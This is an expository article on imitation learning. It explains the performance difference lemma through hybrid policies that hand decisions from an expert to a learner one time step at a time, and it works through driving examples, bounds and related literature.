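# Comparing a learner's policy with an expert's by swapping one time step at a time

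## What problem does the step-by-step swap solve?

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, which may be a person, a planning algorithm or another trained program. The task takes many decisions in a row, such as driving a car, walking on two legs or writing a sentence word by word. The learner rarely copies the expert perfectly, and the step-by-step swap is a proof method for working out how much its errors reduce performance over the whole task. The method starts with the expert making every decision, hands the decisions to the learner one at a time, and adds up the change in performance from each handover.

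*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) begins its history of the field in the late 1980s, and driving has been the standard example since then. Dean Pomerleau drove a vehicle, recorded coarse camera images and his steering angles, and trained a small neural network called ALVINN to predict the angle from the image. The definitions here use the same example.

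### Episodes, policies and rewards

An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a one-minute drive. It consists of time steps, and the number of steps is the horizon, H. Even a short episode can have a long horizon. A controller that acts 20 times a second makes 1,200 decisions in a minute (Kieto, 2026, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*).

At each step t the car is in some state, which includes its position in the lane, its heading, its speed and the traffic around it. The driver picks an action, such as a steering angle. This produces a reward rₜ, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the step went, and a new state, which may depend partly on chance. In the simplest driving example, the reward is 1 for every step on the road and 0 for every step off it.

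A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation and time step, an action or a probability for each action. Call the expert's policy E and the learner's L. The expected total reward of a policy π is

J(π) = the average of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H over all the episodes that can occur when π picks every action.

In the example, J is the average number of steps the car stays on the road, out of a maximum of 1,200. The performance gap is J(E) − J(L). If the expert always stays on the road and the learner manages 900 steps on average, the gap is 300. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) measure imitation by the same difference in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* In their setting, the expert need not be optimal, so a lucky learner can score higher and make the gap negative. The learner observes only the expert's behaviour, never the reward.

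The proofs rely mainly on two more quantities. The state distribution at step t is how likely each state is at that step when a given policy has acted up to then. The expert's is written dᴱₜ and the learner's dᴸₜ. Ten seconds into the drive, at step 200, dᴱₜ puts nearly all its probability on states where the car is near the middle of the lane, while dᴸₜ may put some on states where the car has two wheels on the verge.

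The other quantity is the action value:

Qᴱₜ(s, a) is the expected reward from step t to the end if the car is in state s, takes action a, and E picks every action after that.

Qᴸₜ(s, a) is the same quantity with L driving afterwards. The two can differ because an action's value depends on who drives next. Suppose the car enters a bend with 100 steps left and the wheel stays straight for one step, a twentieth of a second. If a careful driver acts from then on, the car stays on the road and the action is worth 100. If the driver is instead a learner that copes badly away from the middle of the lane, the same action in the same state might be worth 40.

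### Two ways to train a learner

Behaviour cloning trains a learner to predict the expert's actions in recorded episodes, treating each recorded pair of state and action as a separate example. The learner doesn't have to drive a real car during training. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls behaviour cloning the most scalable source of supervision for driving, because human driving logs are abundant.

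In interactive imitation, the learner acts during training, and the expert says what it would have done in the states the learner reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced the best-known version, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger begins with behaviour cloning. Then, in each round, the learner drives, the expert labels every state on the way with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains again on the old and new data together. In early rounds, when the learner is still poor, a coin flip at each step can decide whether the expert's action or the learner's moves the car. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes how the expert's share shrinks from round to round.

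Interaction takes the expert's time, because a person has to judge the situations the learner steers into, sometimes thousands of them. On a real road, it also requires letting a partly trained learner drive.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

The usual way to test a cloned learner is to hold back some expert episodes, show the learner those states, and count how often it picks the expert's action. This works in most of machine learning because the test examples come from the same source as those met in use. Ross and Bagnell (2010) explained in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that it fails here because the learned policy influences the inputs it later has to act on.

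If a car steers slightly too far left, its camera shows the road from a slightly unusual angle at the next time step. The expert's recordings contain few such images, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further from anything in the data. Ordinary problems can cause the first error. Santana lists a network too small to represent the expert, too few demonstrations, flaws in the demonstrations, noisy sensors and control delays.

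The draft textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation* describes an example from a racing game. A simple linear predictor learned to steer from screen images, but the car came off the track three or four times a lap. Neither a weak model nor overfitting was the cause, since the predictor's error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data. Adding more expert data, however much, did not fix the problem. DAgger reduced the failures to nearly zero with the same number of expert examples.

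Current driving systems also do worse when they drive by themselves than when they plan from recorded frames. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded frame, four of the models planned the turn successfully in 86 to 95 per cent of cases. When the same four drove by themselves in simulators built from real driving data, they passed 9 to 68 per cent of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient than NAVSIM's.

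Some of that drop comes from unfamiliar surroundings, since models did much better in the simulator their developers had trained or reported on (64 per cent of turns) than in the others (36 per cent). In a cleaner comparison within one simulator, one model's plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2 to 3 per cent of junction frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and on 12 per cent when it started from positions it had reached itself.

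Gao and colleagues found that training a lane-keeping model on data from its own states improved its driving. The model initially passed 19 per cent of turns in one simulator. Training on human driving logs raised this to 51 per cent, and a DAgger stage, which added examples from the learner's own states, raised it to 76 per cent. That stage also added a rule-based speed controller, which could have caused the improvement, so they removed each part separately. The turns were just as good without the speed controller, but removing the examples lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of three benchmarks.

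A learner's score on expert states can improve steadily without its performance doing the same. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) made the problem as easy as they could, using a simulated walking robot with no randomness in its physics, 1,000 expert episodes of 1,000 steps each, and a learner with the same type of network as the expert. The error on held-out data fell smoothly during training, but the total reward swung sharply, even between versions of the learner a single training update apart, so the held-out error could not be used to pick out the good versions.

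In driving, how well an offline test predicts performance in simulation depends on what the test measures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results across benchmarks in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Among seven methods, the distance between the planned and the recorded path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score in simulation. Smaller distances therefore tended to go with better driving, but with seven methods a correlation that size could easily be chance, and the method with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. An offline score that checks the plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress, and ignores the distance to the recorded path, had a much stronger rank correlation of 0.90 over eight methods, though it still put some of them in the wrong order.

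A cloned learner can perform well despite the mismatch. Kieto trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of simulated driving, and in his own runs it drove for hours without a collision, with no other cars on the road. His recordings started the car slightly off-centre and slightly angled, so the data included some examples of recovery. He reports the result as an observation, not a controlled measurement. A theory of imitation has to explain why the same kind of training, with low error on expert states in both cases, can produce either a car that drives for hours or one that leaves the track several times a lap.

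### Why not compare whole episodes?

A direct way to measure the gap between the two policies is to run both many times and subtract their average total rewards. This works in a simulator with a known reward, but on a public road it means letting an untested learner drive, and many imitation problems have no specified reward. Even where it works, the result is a single number that doesn't show which decisions caused the gap.

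Comparing two episodes step by step works little better. If a learner disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps on the expert's states, it will disagree 1.2 times on average over 1,200 steps. If the disagreements are independent, only about 30 per cent of drives will contain none. With the same start and the same random events, the two drives can match exactly until the first disagreement, but anything may differ after it. Gao and colleagues describe two drives by one model that reached a junction with nearly the same position, heading and speed. The model corrected a small heading error in one drive, but in the other the error grew until the car left the road.

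From that point on, comparing the two drives at step 300 means comparing a car in its lane with a car on the verge, so they need different steering angles. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* similarly notes that once a model deviates from a recorded path, the path the human took may no longer be possible, or even desirable. And if the second car receives no reward at step 300, the cause may be a decision at step 40.

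### Changing who acts at one step

The swap avoids this by never comparing E with L directly. It places a row of hybrid policies between them, each of which follows one of the two policies up to some step and the other from then on. With a horizon of three, and one letter for whoever acts at each step, the row is

EEE → LEE → LLE → LLL.

The learner makes the first decision in both of the middle two, so they have the same state distribution at step 2. The expert acts at step 2 in one and the learner does in the other, and the expert acts at step 3 in both. Any difference in expected total reward must therefore come from the decision at step 2.

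Here, "all else fixed" means that who acts at each of the other steps doesn't change. The car may be somewhere else at step 3, and everything after may look different, but all of that follows from a single decision, and the action value already includes it. Each swap therefore compares two actions in the same state, with the same driver afterwards, instead of two whole futures. After H swaps, the learner has replaced the expert at every step. The H changes in performance add up to exactly the performance gap, because the performance of each policy in between is added once and subtracted once.

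Ross and colleagues build their proof on this row of hybrids, in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Each hybrid switches from learner to expert once, at a fixed step, unlike the coin-flip mixture that DAgger can use while collecting data. The hybrids can also be run in practice. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes a training scheme in which the learned policy drives for the first few steps before "turning over the wheel to the teacher". The order can also be reversed, so that the expert acts first and the learner finishes. Each decision is then judged by the loss it causes when the learner takes the remaining steps.

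One small difference can lead to many failures when the learner has to deal with it. In another of their experiments, Gao and colleagues chose turns that a model normally passed, rotated the car by four degrees at the junction entry, and let the model drive on. Each of the three models they tried then failed between about a fifth and a third of the turns when the rotation was toward that model's weak side. This experiment is related to the swap but isn't an instance of it, because it changed the state and not the driver.

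A user wants an upper bound on the performance gap between learner and expert, computed from errors that can be measured one step at a time. Ross and colleagues want the bound to hold for any bounded cost function, since the true one may be unknown. The calculation needs two inputs. The first is the disagreement rate ε, the average probability per step that learner and expert choose different actions, under a specified distribution of states. Held-out recordings are enough to estimate ε on the expert's states, but estimating it on the learner's states requires letting the learner act and asking the expert for labels. The second input is a limit on how much one disagreement can add to the gap. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is at most the number of steps left, which for behaviour cloning leads to Ross and Bagnell's bound that grows with the square of the horizon. The limit can be much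 lower if whoever drives next can steer back into the lane, but that depends on the road and the driver and can't be determined from the disagreement rate.

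## How do the one-step differences add up to the whole gap?

Swapping one time step at a time gives an exact formula for the gap in terms of state distributions and action values. The formula has two versions, depending on whether the learner or the expert acts first.

### Two rows of hybrids

In the learner-first order, let Aₜ be the policy in which the learner acts at steps 1 to t and the expert acts at all later steps. A₀ is then the expert and A_H the learner. With three steps the row is EEE, LEE, LLE, LLL, as before. Now add up the changes along it:

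J(E) − J(L) = Σₜ [J(Aₜ₋₁) − J(Aₜ)], with t running from 1 to H.

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between J(A₀) and J(A_H) cancels.

In the expert-first order, let Bₜ be the policy in which the expert acts at steps 1 to t and the learner acts afterwards. This row starts at the learner, B₀, and ends at the expert, B_H. With three steps it is LLL, ELL, EEL, EEE, and the sum is

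J(E) − J(L) = Σₜ [J(Bₜ) − J(Bₜ₋₁)].

Telescoping alone proves very little, because it works for any list of policies with the expert at one end and the learner at the other, even if the policies in between are unrelated to both. The hybrids are useful because consecutive ones differ at only one time step.

### Why each difference comes down to one decision

Take two neighbours in the learner-first row, Aₜ₋₁ and Aₜ, and go through an episode from the start.

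1. At steps 1 to t − 1 the learner acts in both. The episodes begin from the same distribution of starting states, the same rule picks each action, and the same environment produces each new state. Everything before the decision at step t therefore has the same probabilities under both policies. The expected rewards up to step t − 1 are equal and cancel, and the state at step t has the distribution dᴸₜ in both cases.
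2. At step t the policies differ. In state s, Aₜ₋₁ takes action a with the expert's probability, Eₜ(a | s), and Aₜ takes it with the learner's, Lₜ(a | s).
3. From step t + 1 on the expert acts in both. Given the state s and the action a at step t, the rest of the episode has the same probabilities under both policies, so the expected reward from step t to the end is Qᴱₜ(s, a) in both.

Averaging over actions and then over states gives the expected reward from step t onwards. For Aₜ₋₁ it is Σₛ dᴸₜ(s) Σₐ Eₜ(a | s) Qᴱₜ(s, a), and for Aₜ it is the same expression with Lₜ in place of Eₜ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

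J(Aₜ₋₁) − J(Aₜ) = Σₛ dᴸₜ(s) Σₐ [Eₜ(a | s) − Lₜ(a | s)] Qᴱₜ(s, a).

A shorthand makes this easier to read. Write Qᴱₜ(s, E) for the average of Qᴱₜ(s, a) over the actions the expert might pick in s, and Qᴱₜ(s, L) for the average over the actions the learner might pick. In both cases the expert acts from step t + 1 on. Summing over all steps then gives the learner-first identity:

**J(E) − J(L) = Σₜ (average over s from dᴸₜ) of [Qᴱₜ(s, E) − Qᴱₜ(s, L)].**

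If both policies are deterministic, the bracket is zero in every state where they choose the same action, so only disagreements contribute to the gap. With continuous states or actions, integrals replace the sums.

For the expert-first order the same three steps apply with the roles exchanged. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, wrote this version out in full. They compare Bₜ with Bₜ₋₁, note that the expert acts before step t in both, and then look at each later reward separately instead of at their total. Given the state and action at step t, the learner produces all the later rewards in both policies. The result is the expert-first identity:

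**J(E) − J(L) = Σₜ (average over s from dᴱₜ) of [Qᴸₜ(s, E) − Qᴸₜ(s, L)].**

Their appendix has a "less than or equal" sign at the subtraction, but the two sides are equal. The first real inequality comes one line later, where they replace the action values with the worst possible ones.

In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) write the sum as an average, so the gap is H times the expected difference at a step chosen uniformly at random. This suits experiments because one can pick a random step, test a decision there, and get an unbiased sample of the gap per step.

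The learner can take over the steps in any order, and the sum still telescopes. Three steps allow six orders, but only the two above give terms that use one policy's states and one policy's action values throughout. Suppose the learner takes over step 2 first, then step 1, then step 3, so that the row is EEE, ELE, LLE, LLL. When the learner takes over step 1, the learner acts at step 2 and the expert at step 3, so the action value at step 1 is for that mixture of the two policies. Longer horizons allow more such mixtures.

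### A road with three steps

A small example with a car and a horizon of 3 illustrates both identities. While the car is on the road, the right action earns 1. A wrong action earns 0 and takes the car off the road permanently, after which every reward is 0. The expert always picks the right action, and the learner picks the wrong one with probability 0.1 at each step.

The expert earns J(E) = 3. The learner earns the first reward with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and the third with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so J(L) = 2.439 and the gap is 0.561.

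In the learner-first row, LEE earns 3 if the learner's one action is right and nothing otherwise, so it averages 2.7. LLE averages 0.9 at the first step and 0.81 at the second. It also averages 0.81 at the third, because the expert always keeps a car on the road if it is still there, so its total is 2.52. The performances in the row are 3, 2.7, 2.52 and 2.439, and the drops between them are 0.300, 0.180 and 0.081.

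The identity gives the same numbers without running the hybrids. At step 2 the learner's car is on the road with probability 0.9. If the expert drives the remaining steps, the right action there is worth 2 and the wrong one is worth 0. The expert's choice is worth 2. The learner chooses the right action with probability 0.9, so its choice is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, which is 0.2 less. Off the road both choices are worth 0, so the term for step 2 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.180.

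In the expert-first row, ELL earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and EEL earns 1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9. The performances from LLL to EEE are 2.439, 2.71, 2.9 and 3, so they rise by 0.271, 0.190 and 0.100. At step 2, the car is now certainly on the road, because the expert has driven so far. The right action is now worth only 1.9, because the learner takes the last step and may fail there. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1.9 lowers performance by 0.190.

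A third way to split the gap is easy to confuse with these two. It assigns each part of the gap to the time step at which the learner, acting alone, loses that reward.

| Step | Learner-first term | Expert-first term | Reward missing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.271 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.100 | 0.271 |
| Total | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.561 |

The last column lists each loss at the step where the reward is missed, while the two orders assign it to the decision that caused it. A learner on its own misses 0.271 of the third reward, but in the learner-first order only 0.081 of the gap comes from the third decision. The rest of that missing reward was lost by cars that had already left the road. In this example, the expert-first column is the last column in reverse order because the learner's error rate is the same at every step. The two columns don't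 mirror each other in general.

On this road, each learner-first term is the probability that the first error comes at step t, ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, times the remaining H − t + 1 rewards, which the learner then loses. With ε = 0.1 and H = 3, the terms are 0.300, 0.180 and 0.081. Rajaraman and colleagues open their paper with an informal version of this argument, in which a learner errs with probability ε per step and is completely lost after its first error. They offer it as intuition for the general case, but the calculation is exact on this road.

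### Pairing states with the right action values

Each identity takes its states from one policy and its action values from the other. Taking both from the same policy gives a wrong answer. On the three-step road, taking both from the expert gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is too high, and taking both from the learner gives 0.271 + 0.171 + 0.081 = 0.523, which is too low.

The second number, 0.523, is the rate at which the learner's performance begins to improve as it moves towards the expert. If the learner lets the expert decide with a small probability α at every step, its expected reward rises by about 0.523α. With α = 0.1, the error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.09, and the expected reward rises by 0.053, from 2.439 to about 2.492. Replacing the learner with the expert entirely raises the expected reward by 0.561.

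Kakade and Langford (2002) called this difference a "measure mismatch" in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy from rewards, without an expert to copy. A small change in the policy improves performance in proportion to the better actions available in the states the policy visits now, but the distance to the best policy depends on the better actions available in the states the best policy would visit.

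The two numbers are close on the three-step road, but they can be very far apart in other problems. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, a program has to reach a goal on a line and picks at random among three actions, two of which lead away from the goal. If the line has length 50, the program needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to get there. In the states it visits in practice, no action looks noticeably better than another, so the estimated rate of improvement is zero even though a far better policy exists.

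### The terms have signs

The proof does not require a term to be positive. A term is negative when the learner's decision at that step leads to more reward than the expert's would, with the same policy acting afterwards in both cases.

A driving problem in Ross and Bagnell's 2014 paper shows how this happens. A driver can reach a goal by a short, very narrow road with cliffs on either side, or by a longer, safer one. The expert takes the narrow road without trouble. We suppose the learner would fall off it but can manage the long road, and takes that. We treat the task as two decisions, choosing a road and then driving it, and set the total reward for the episode to 1 for the short road, 0.8 for the long one and 0 for a fall. The gap is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

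In the learner-first order, the hybrid is LE, where the learner chooses the long road and the expert drives it, for a reward of 0.8. The choice of road contributes 0.2 and the driving contributes 0. In the expert-first order, the hybrid is EL, where the expert chooses the narrow road and the learner drives it, for a reward of 0. The choice of road contributes 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and the driving contributes 1 − 0 = 1. Both pairs of terms add up to 0.2. The choice of road has a negative term in the expert-first order because the road that is best for the expert is one the learner can't drive.

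If the expert is optimal, no learner-first term can be negative, because in every state the expert's choice has the highest value of any action when the expert also acts afterwards. Expert-first terms can be negative even then, as in the cliff road example.

When the expert is not optimal, terms of either kind can be negative. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) trained learners on simulated control tasks using the experts' action values. Their best learners scored 25 per cent more than the expert at balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 5.8 per cent more at swinging up a two-part arm. When a learner outscores its expert, the negative terms must outweigh the positive ones in both orders. A bound that replaces each term with its absolute value ignores the cancellation between positive and negative terms.

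### What the proof needs

Both policies must act in the same environment, with the same starting states, the same chances of moving from one state to the next and the same rewards. These chances may change from one time step to the next, as in the definitions Sun and colleagues use, but the environment must not respond to who is acting. If other drivers keep their distance from a car with a learner's sign, and the sign is removed whenever the expert drives, two neighbouring hybrids differ in more than one action and the third line of the proof fails.

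It must also be possible to switch from one policy to the other at any step. Each policy therefore needs a defined action in every state the other can reach, including states it would never reach by itself. A careful driver may never have had two wheels on the verge, but the learner-first order depends on what that driver would do there. The new policy must also take over immediately. If a person needs two seconds to get their bearings after taking the wheel, the car isn't following E during that time, and Qᴱ doesn't describe what happens.

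The proof assumes that the state and action at step t determine the probabilities of everything that follows. A policy that remembers earlier images breaks this assumption if "state" means only the car's present position and speed. Treating the whole history up to step t as the state solves this problem. Sun and colleagues ran experiments with a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a running summary of the past from step to step, and they define its policy over all the observations and actions so far.

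A hybrid that switches to such a network at step t must give it the first t − 1 steps as input, even though the other policy acted in them. If the network instead starts with an empty memory when it takes over, the sum still telescopes, but the network's memory begins at step t in one hybrid and at step t + 1 in the next. The two hybrids may then act differently at every later step, so the difference between them no longer comes from one decision.

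The proof still works when a policy sees only part of the state. Ross and Bagnell noted in 2014 that their derivations don't require full observability. The proof uses only the learner's probability of each action in each true state of the world, and a camera-based learner still has those probabilities. The true state has to include whatever either policy reacts to, so if the human expert hears a siren that the camera can't record, the state must include the siren.

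The same paper uses a policy that picks one of several trained learners at random when the episode begins and follows it to the end. This choice is also a kind of memory. It is simplest to apply the identity to each learner separately and average the gaps, as Ross and Bagnell do.

The proof doesn't require the expert to be good, the learner to resemble the expert or have learned from it, or anyone to observe the rewards. The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 matters only for bounding the size of the terms.

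### Tasks without a fixed end

For a task that goes on indefinitely, researchers often use a discounted total, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. There are then infinitely many hybrids, but the one-step differences still add up to the whole gap. If rewards are between 0 and 1, those after step T add at most γᵀ/(1 − γ) to the total, so the performance of a hybrid that follows the learner for the first T steps approaches the learner's as T grows.

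Each one-step difference now carries the weight γᵗ⁻¹. Let dᴸ be the learner's discounted state distribution, meaning the average of dᴸ₁, dᴸ₂, dᴸ₃ and so on with weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on. These weights add up to 1. If neither the environment nor the policies change with time, action values need no step number, and the learner-first identity becomes

J(E) − J(L) = 1/(1 − γ) × (average over s from dᴸ) of [Qᴱ(s, E) − Qᴱ(s, L)].

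Exchanging the learner and the expert gives the expert-first form, which uses dᴱ and Qᴸ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) plays the same role as the number of steps in the finite-horizon case.

If the road example runs forever with γ = 0.9, the expert earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the learner earns 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, so the gap is about 5.26. In the learner-first order, the terms are 1, 0.81, 0.81² and so on, because the discount and the chance of still being on the road each shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. Their sum is 1/0.19, or 5.26. In the expert-first order, the car is always on the road, and the right action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26 if the learner drives afterwards. A one-in-ten chance of losing that lowers the expected return by 0.526 at each step, and summing over the discounted steps multiplies this by 10, which gives 5.26 again.

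### Where the identity comes from

Most papers call the result the performance difference lemma. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) state it for a finite horizon in the learner-first form and credit it to Ronald Howard's 1960 work and to Kakade and Langford. Howard was studying policy iteration, a method that repeatedly replaces a policy with one that picks better actions according to the old policy's values.

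Kakade and Langford proved the discounted version for any two policies. They state it in terms of the advantage of an action, which is the action's value minus the average value of the policy's own choices in that state. The first policy's performance minus the second's equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the actions the first policy takes in the states it visits, where the advantages are computed from the second policy's values. Taking the expert as the first policy and the learner as the second gives the expert-first identity. Swapping them gives the learner-first identity with the sign reversed.

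Their proof has no hybrids in it. Translated to a finite horizon, it follows a single episode in which the learner drives. Write Vₜ for Qᴱₜ(sₜ, E), the reward the expert could expect from the current state onwards, and add and subtract it at every step:

r₁ + … + r_H = V₁ + [r₁ + V₂ − V₁] + [r₂ + V₃ − V₂] + … + [r_H − V_H].

Averaging both sides over the learner's episodes turns the left side into J(L) and V₁ into J(E). The bracket for step t becomes the average of Qᴱₜ(s, L) − Qᴱₜ(s, E), because rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ is on average the value of the learner's action with the expert acting afterwards. This is the learner-first identity again. With only the first t brackets included, the right side is r₁ + … + rₜ + Vₜ₊₁, the learner's reward over t steps plus the expert's expected reward from there. Its average is J(Aₜ), so the hybrids' performances are the partial sums of Kakade and Langford's calculation.

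Kakade and Langford used the lemma to compare an optimal policy with the one their algorithm had found, averaging over the optimal policy's states. This is the expert-first order if we treat the optimal policy as the expert. Work on imitation used the learner-first order. Ross and colleagues gave the explicit proof with hybrids in 2011 and described it as similar to one in Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper. They work with costs, so a worse policy has a higher total, and they go through the row of hybrids from the learner's end. The first two lines of their proof, the telescoping sum and the one-step differences, are equalities. The third line is an inequality because it replaces each difference with the chance of a disagreement times the most that one disagreement can add to the total cost.

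In 2014 Ross and Bagnell restated the result for any two policies, used the name "performance difference lemma", and kept the proof by hybrids. They cite Kakade and Langford, a 2003 paper by Bagnell and others, and Kakade's doctoral thesis from the same year. In 2020 Rajaraman and colleagues brought the expert-first row into the theory of behaviour cloning, where the recorded episodes contain only the expert's states.

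## Does it matter which policy acts first?

Which policy acts first doesn't change the total gap between the learner and the expert, but it changes what someone needs to know to calculate it. Taking both the states and the action values from the expert would often be easier, but the resulting sum only approximates the gap and can miss a large part of it.

### Four combinations of states and action values

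The two identities each take states from one policy and action values from the other. The other two combinations, the all-expert and all-learner estimates, take both from the same policy. On the three-step road, the all-expert estimate was 0.600 and the all-learner estimate was 0.523, while the exact gap was 0.561.

The errors on that road are small, but they grow if the car can return. Suppose that off the road, one action earns 1 and brings the car back, while any other action earns 0 and leaves it there. The expert always takes the returning action, and the learner never does. The learner still errs with probability 0.1 on the road. Since its car never comes back, it earns the same 2.439 as before, and the gap is still 0.561. The four sums are now as follows.

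- **Learner's states, expert's values.** A wrong decision costs exactly 1, on the road or off it, because the expert recovers at the next step. Step 1 contributes 0.100. At step 2 the car is off the road with probability 0.1, and there the learner is always wrong, so the term is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.190. Step 3 contributes 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.19 × 1 = 0.271. The total is 0.561.
- **Expert's states, learner's values.** The expert's car is always on the road, and an error there costs everything that follows, because the learner never returns. The terms are 0.271, 0.190 and 0.100, as on the original road, and the total is 0.561.
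- **Both from the expert.** The car is always on the road and an error costs 1, so the total is 3 × 0.1 = 0.300.
- **Both from the learner.** Step 1 contributes 0.271. At step 2, cars on the road contribute 0.9 × 0.190 = 0.171. For a car off the road, the expert's action would earn 1 at once and 0.9 on average at the last step, and the learner's earns nothing, which adds 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.190. Step 3 contributes 0.271. The total is 0.903.

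| | Expert's action values | Learner's action values |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert's states** | Approximate: 0.600 on the original road, 0.300 on the returnable road | Exact: 0.561 on both |
| **Learner's states** | Exact: 0.561 on both | Approximate: 0.523 on the original road, 0.903 on the returnable road |

The all-expert and all-learner estimates are each too high on one road and too low on the other, so neither is an upper or a lower bound. On the original road, the all-expert estimate counts errors at steps 2 and 3 as if the car were certain to still be on the road. On the returnable road, it leaves out the learner's failure to return. Also on this road, the all-learner estimate counts that failure first as a consequence of leaving the road and then again at each step the car stays off.

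A second learner makes the same errors on the road but always returns to it, and its gap is only 0.281. The all-expert estimate is 0.300 for both learners, because it doesn't depend on what they do off the road.

### What the exact sums require

*Of Moments and Matching*, a 2021 paper on imitation, calls the two exact combinations "on-Q" (the learner's states with the expert's action values) and "off-Q" (the expert's states with the learner's action values).

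The on-Q sum requires the expert's answers in the learner's states, as in interactive imitation. The answers show where the two disagree but not how much each disagreement reduces the total reward. Measuring that reduction requires letting the expert take over and recording the rewards until the episode ends. Viano and colleagues point out that in the usual interactive setting, where the learner sees the expert's actions but no rewards, it is unclear how to estimate the expert's values directly. Their method instead guards against every value function in a set of candidates. It trains the learner one time step at a time, starting with the first, because the states at step t depend only on the learner's decisions before t. Once those are fixed, the training states for step t no longer change.

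The off-Q sum has the opposite dependence. The states come from recordings, but the value of an action at step t depends on everything the learner does afterwards, including in states that appear in no recording. In a simulator, one can put the learner into a recorded state, force one action and let it finish. Without a simulator, one usually substitutes the worst-case value.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, use the worst case for chatbots trained on stored conversations. Their bound multiplies the new policy's deviation from the old one at each turn of the stored conversations by the number of turns left, then adds up the results. Their example is a maths tutor that makes a small logical error. A real student would object or become confused, but the stored conversations contain no such exchange, so they don't show how the tutor would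 respond. The bound multiplies by the number of turns left because the tutor might handle all of them badly.

The two exact sums also divide the gap differently. On the returnable road, 0.271 of the gap comes from errors on the road and 0.290 from the failure to return in the learner-first sum, while all of it comes from errors on the road in the expert-first sum. Both are correct, but only the learner-first sum shows that teaching the car to return would help.

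*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) shows that which policy acts first matters for training. It studies tasks such as labelling each word in a sentence with its part of speech, and compares ways of generating training examples that differ in which policy acts before the decision and which finishes afterwards. In one of its examples, two first actions are equally good if the expert finishes, but one leads to a state the expert never visits, where the learner must choose between a good and a bad action. Training on the expert's states with the expert's values doesn't penalize the learner for going there, because the all-expert estimate for the first action is zero however badly the learner does next. It also never teaches the learner which action to take in that state.

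Using the learner's values doesn't necessarily solve this, even though the expert-first sum is exact. In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, the learner's inputs don't distinguish the two first actions, so it can only pick at random. It then chooses badly in the unfamiliar state. The expert-first sum assigns the loss to the first decision, which the learner can't improve. It could improve the later decision, but that decision never appears in its training data.

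The learner-first combination also has a weakness if the expert is not optimal. An action may look slightly worse than another when the expert finishes the trial but be far better when the learner does. Chang and colleagues therefore generate the states with the learner and choose at random whether the expert or the learner finishes each trial. This allows the learner to outperform a poor expert, as they intended.

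### How large is the error of the all-expert estimate?

Write cₜ(s) for the cost of one learner decision in state s when the expert acts afterwards:

cₜ(s) = Qᴱₜ(s, E) − Qᴱₜ(s, L).

The exact gap averages this cost over the learner's states, and the all-expert estimate averages the same cost over the expert's states. Subtracting the estimate from the gap leaves the remainder:

**Remainder = Σₜ Σₛ [dᴸₜ(s) − dᴱₜ(s)] × cₜ(s).**

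The remainder is a sum of products, each multiplying the difference between the state distributions by the cost of the learner's decision. If both factors are proportional to a small number α, the remainder is proportional to α², or second order. Making α ten times smaller then makes the remainder a hundred times smaller.

Suppose the expert's and learner's action probabilities differ by at most α in total variation distance in every state. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the smallest chance of disagreement we can achieve by drawing both actions with shared random numbers. We can then bound the remainder in three steps.

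1. Run both policies with the same random events. The chance that they have disagreed at least once before step t is at most (t − 1)α. Until they disagree, they are in the same state.
2. In any state, the learner's decision changes the expected reward by at most α times the number of steps left, so cₜ(s) lies between −α(H − t + 1) and α(H − t + 1).
3. The averages of cₜ over the two state distributions therefore differ by at most (t − 1)α × 2α(H − t + 1).

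Adding up the steps gives

|Remainder| ≤ α² × H(H² − 1)/3.

If the expert is optimal, cₜ(s) is never negative and the bound halves, to 0.040 for H = 3 and α = 0.1. The actual remainder on the original road is 0.561 − 0.600 = −0.039, so the bound is nearly tight there.

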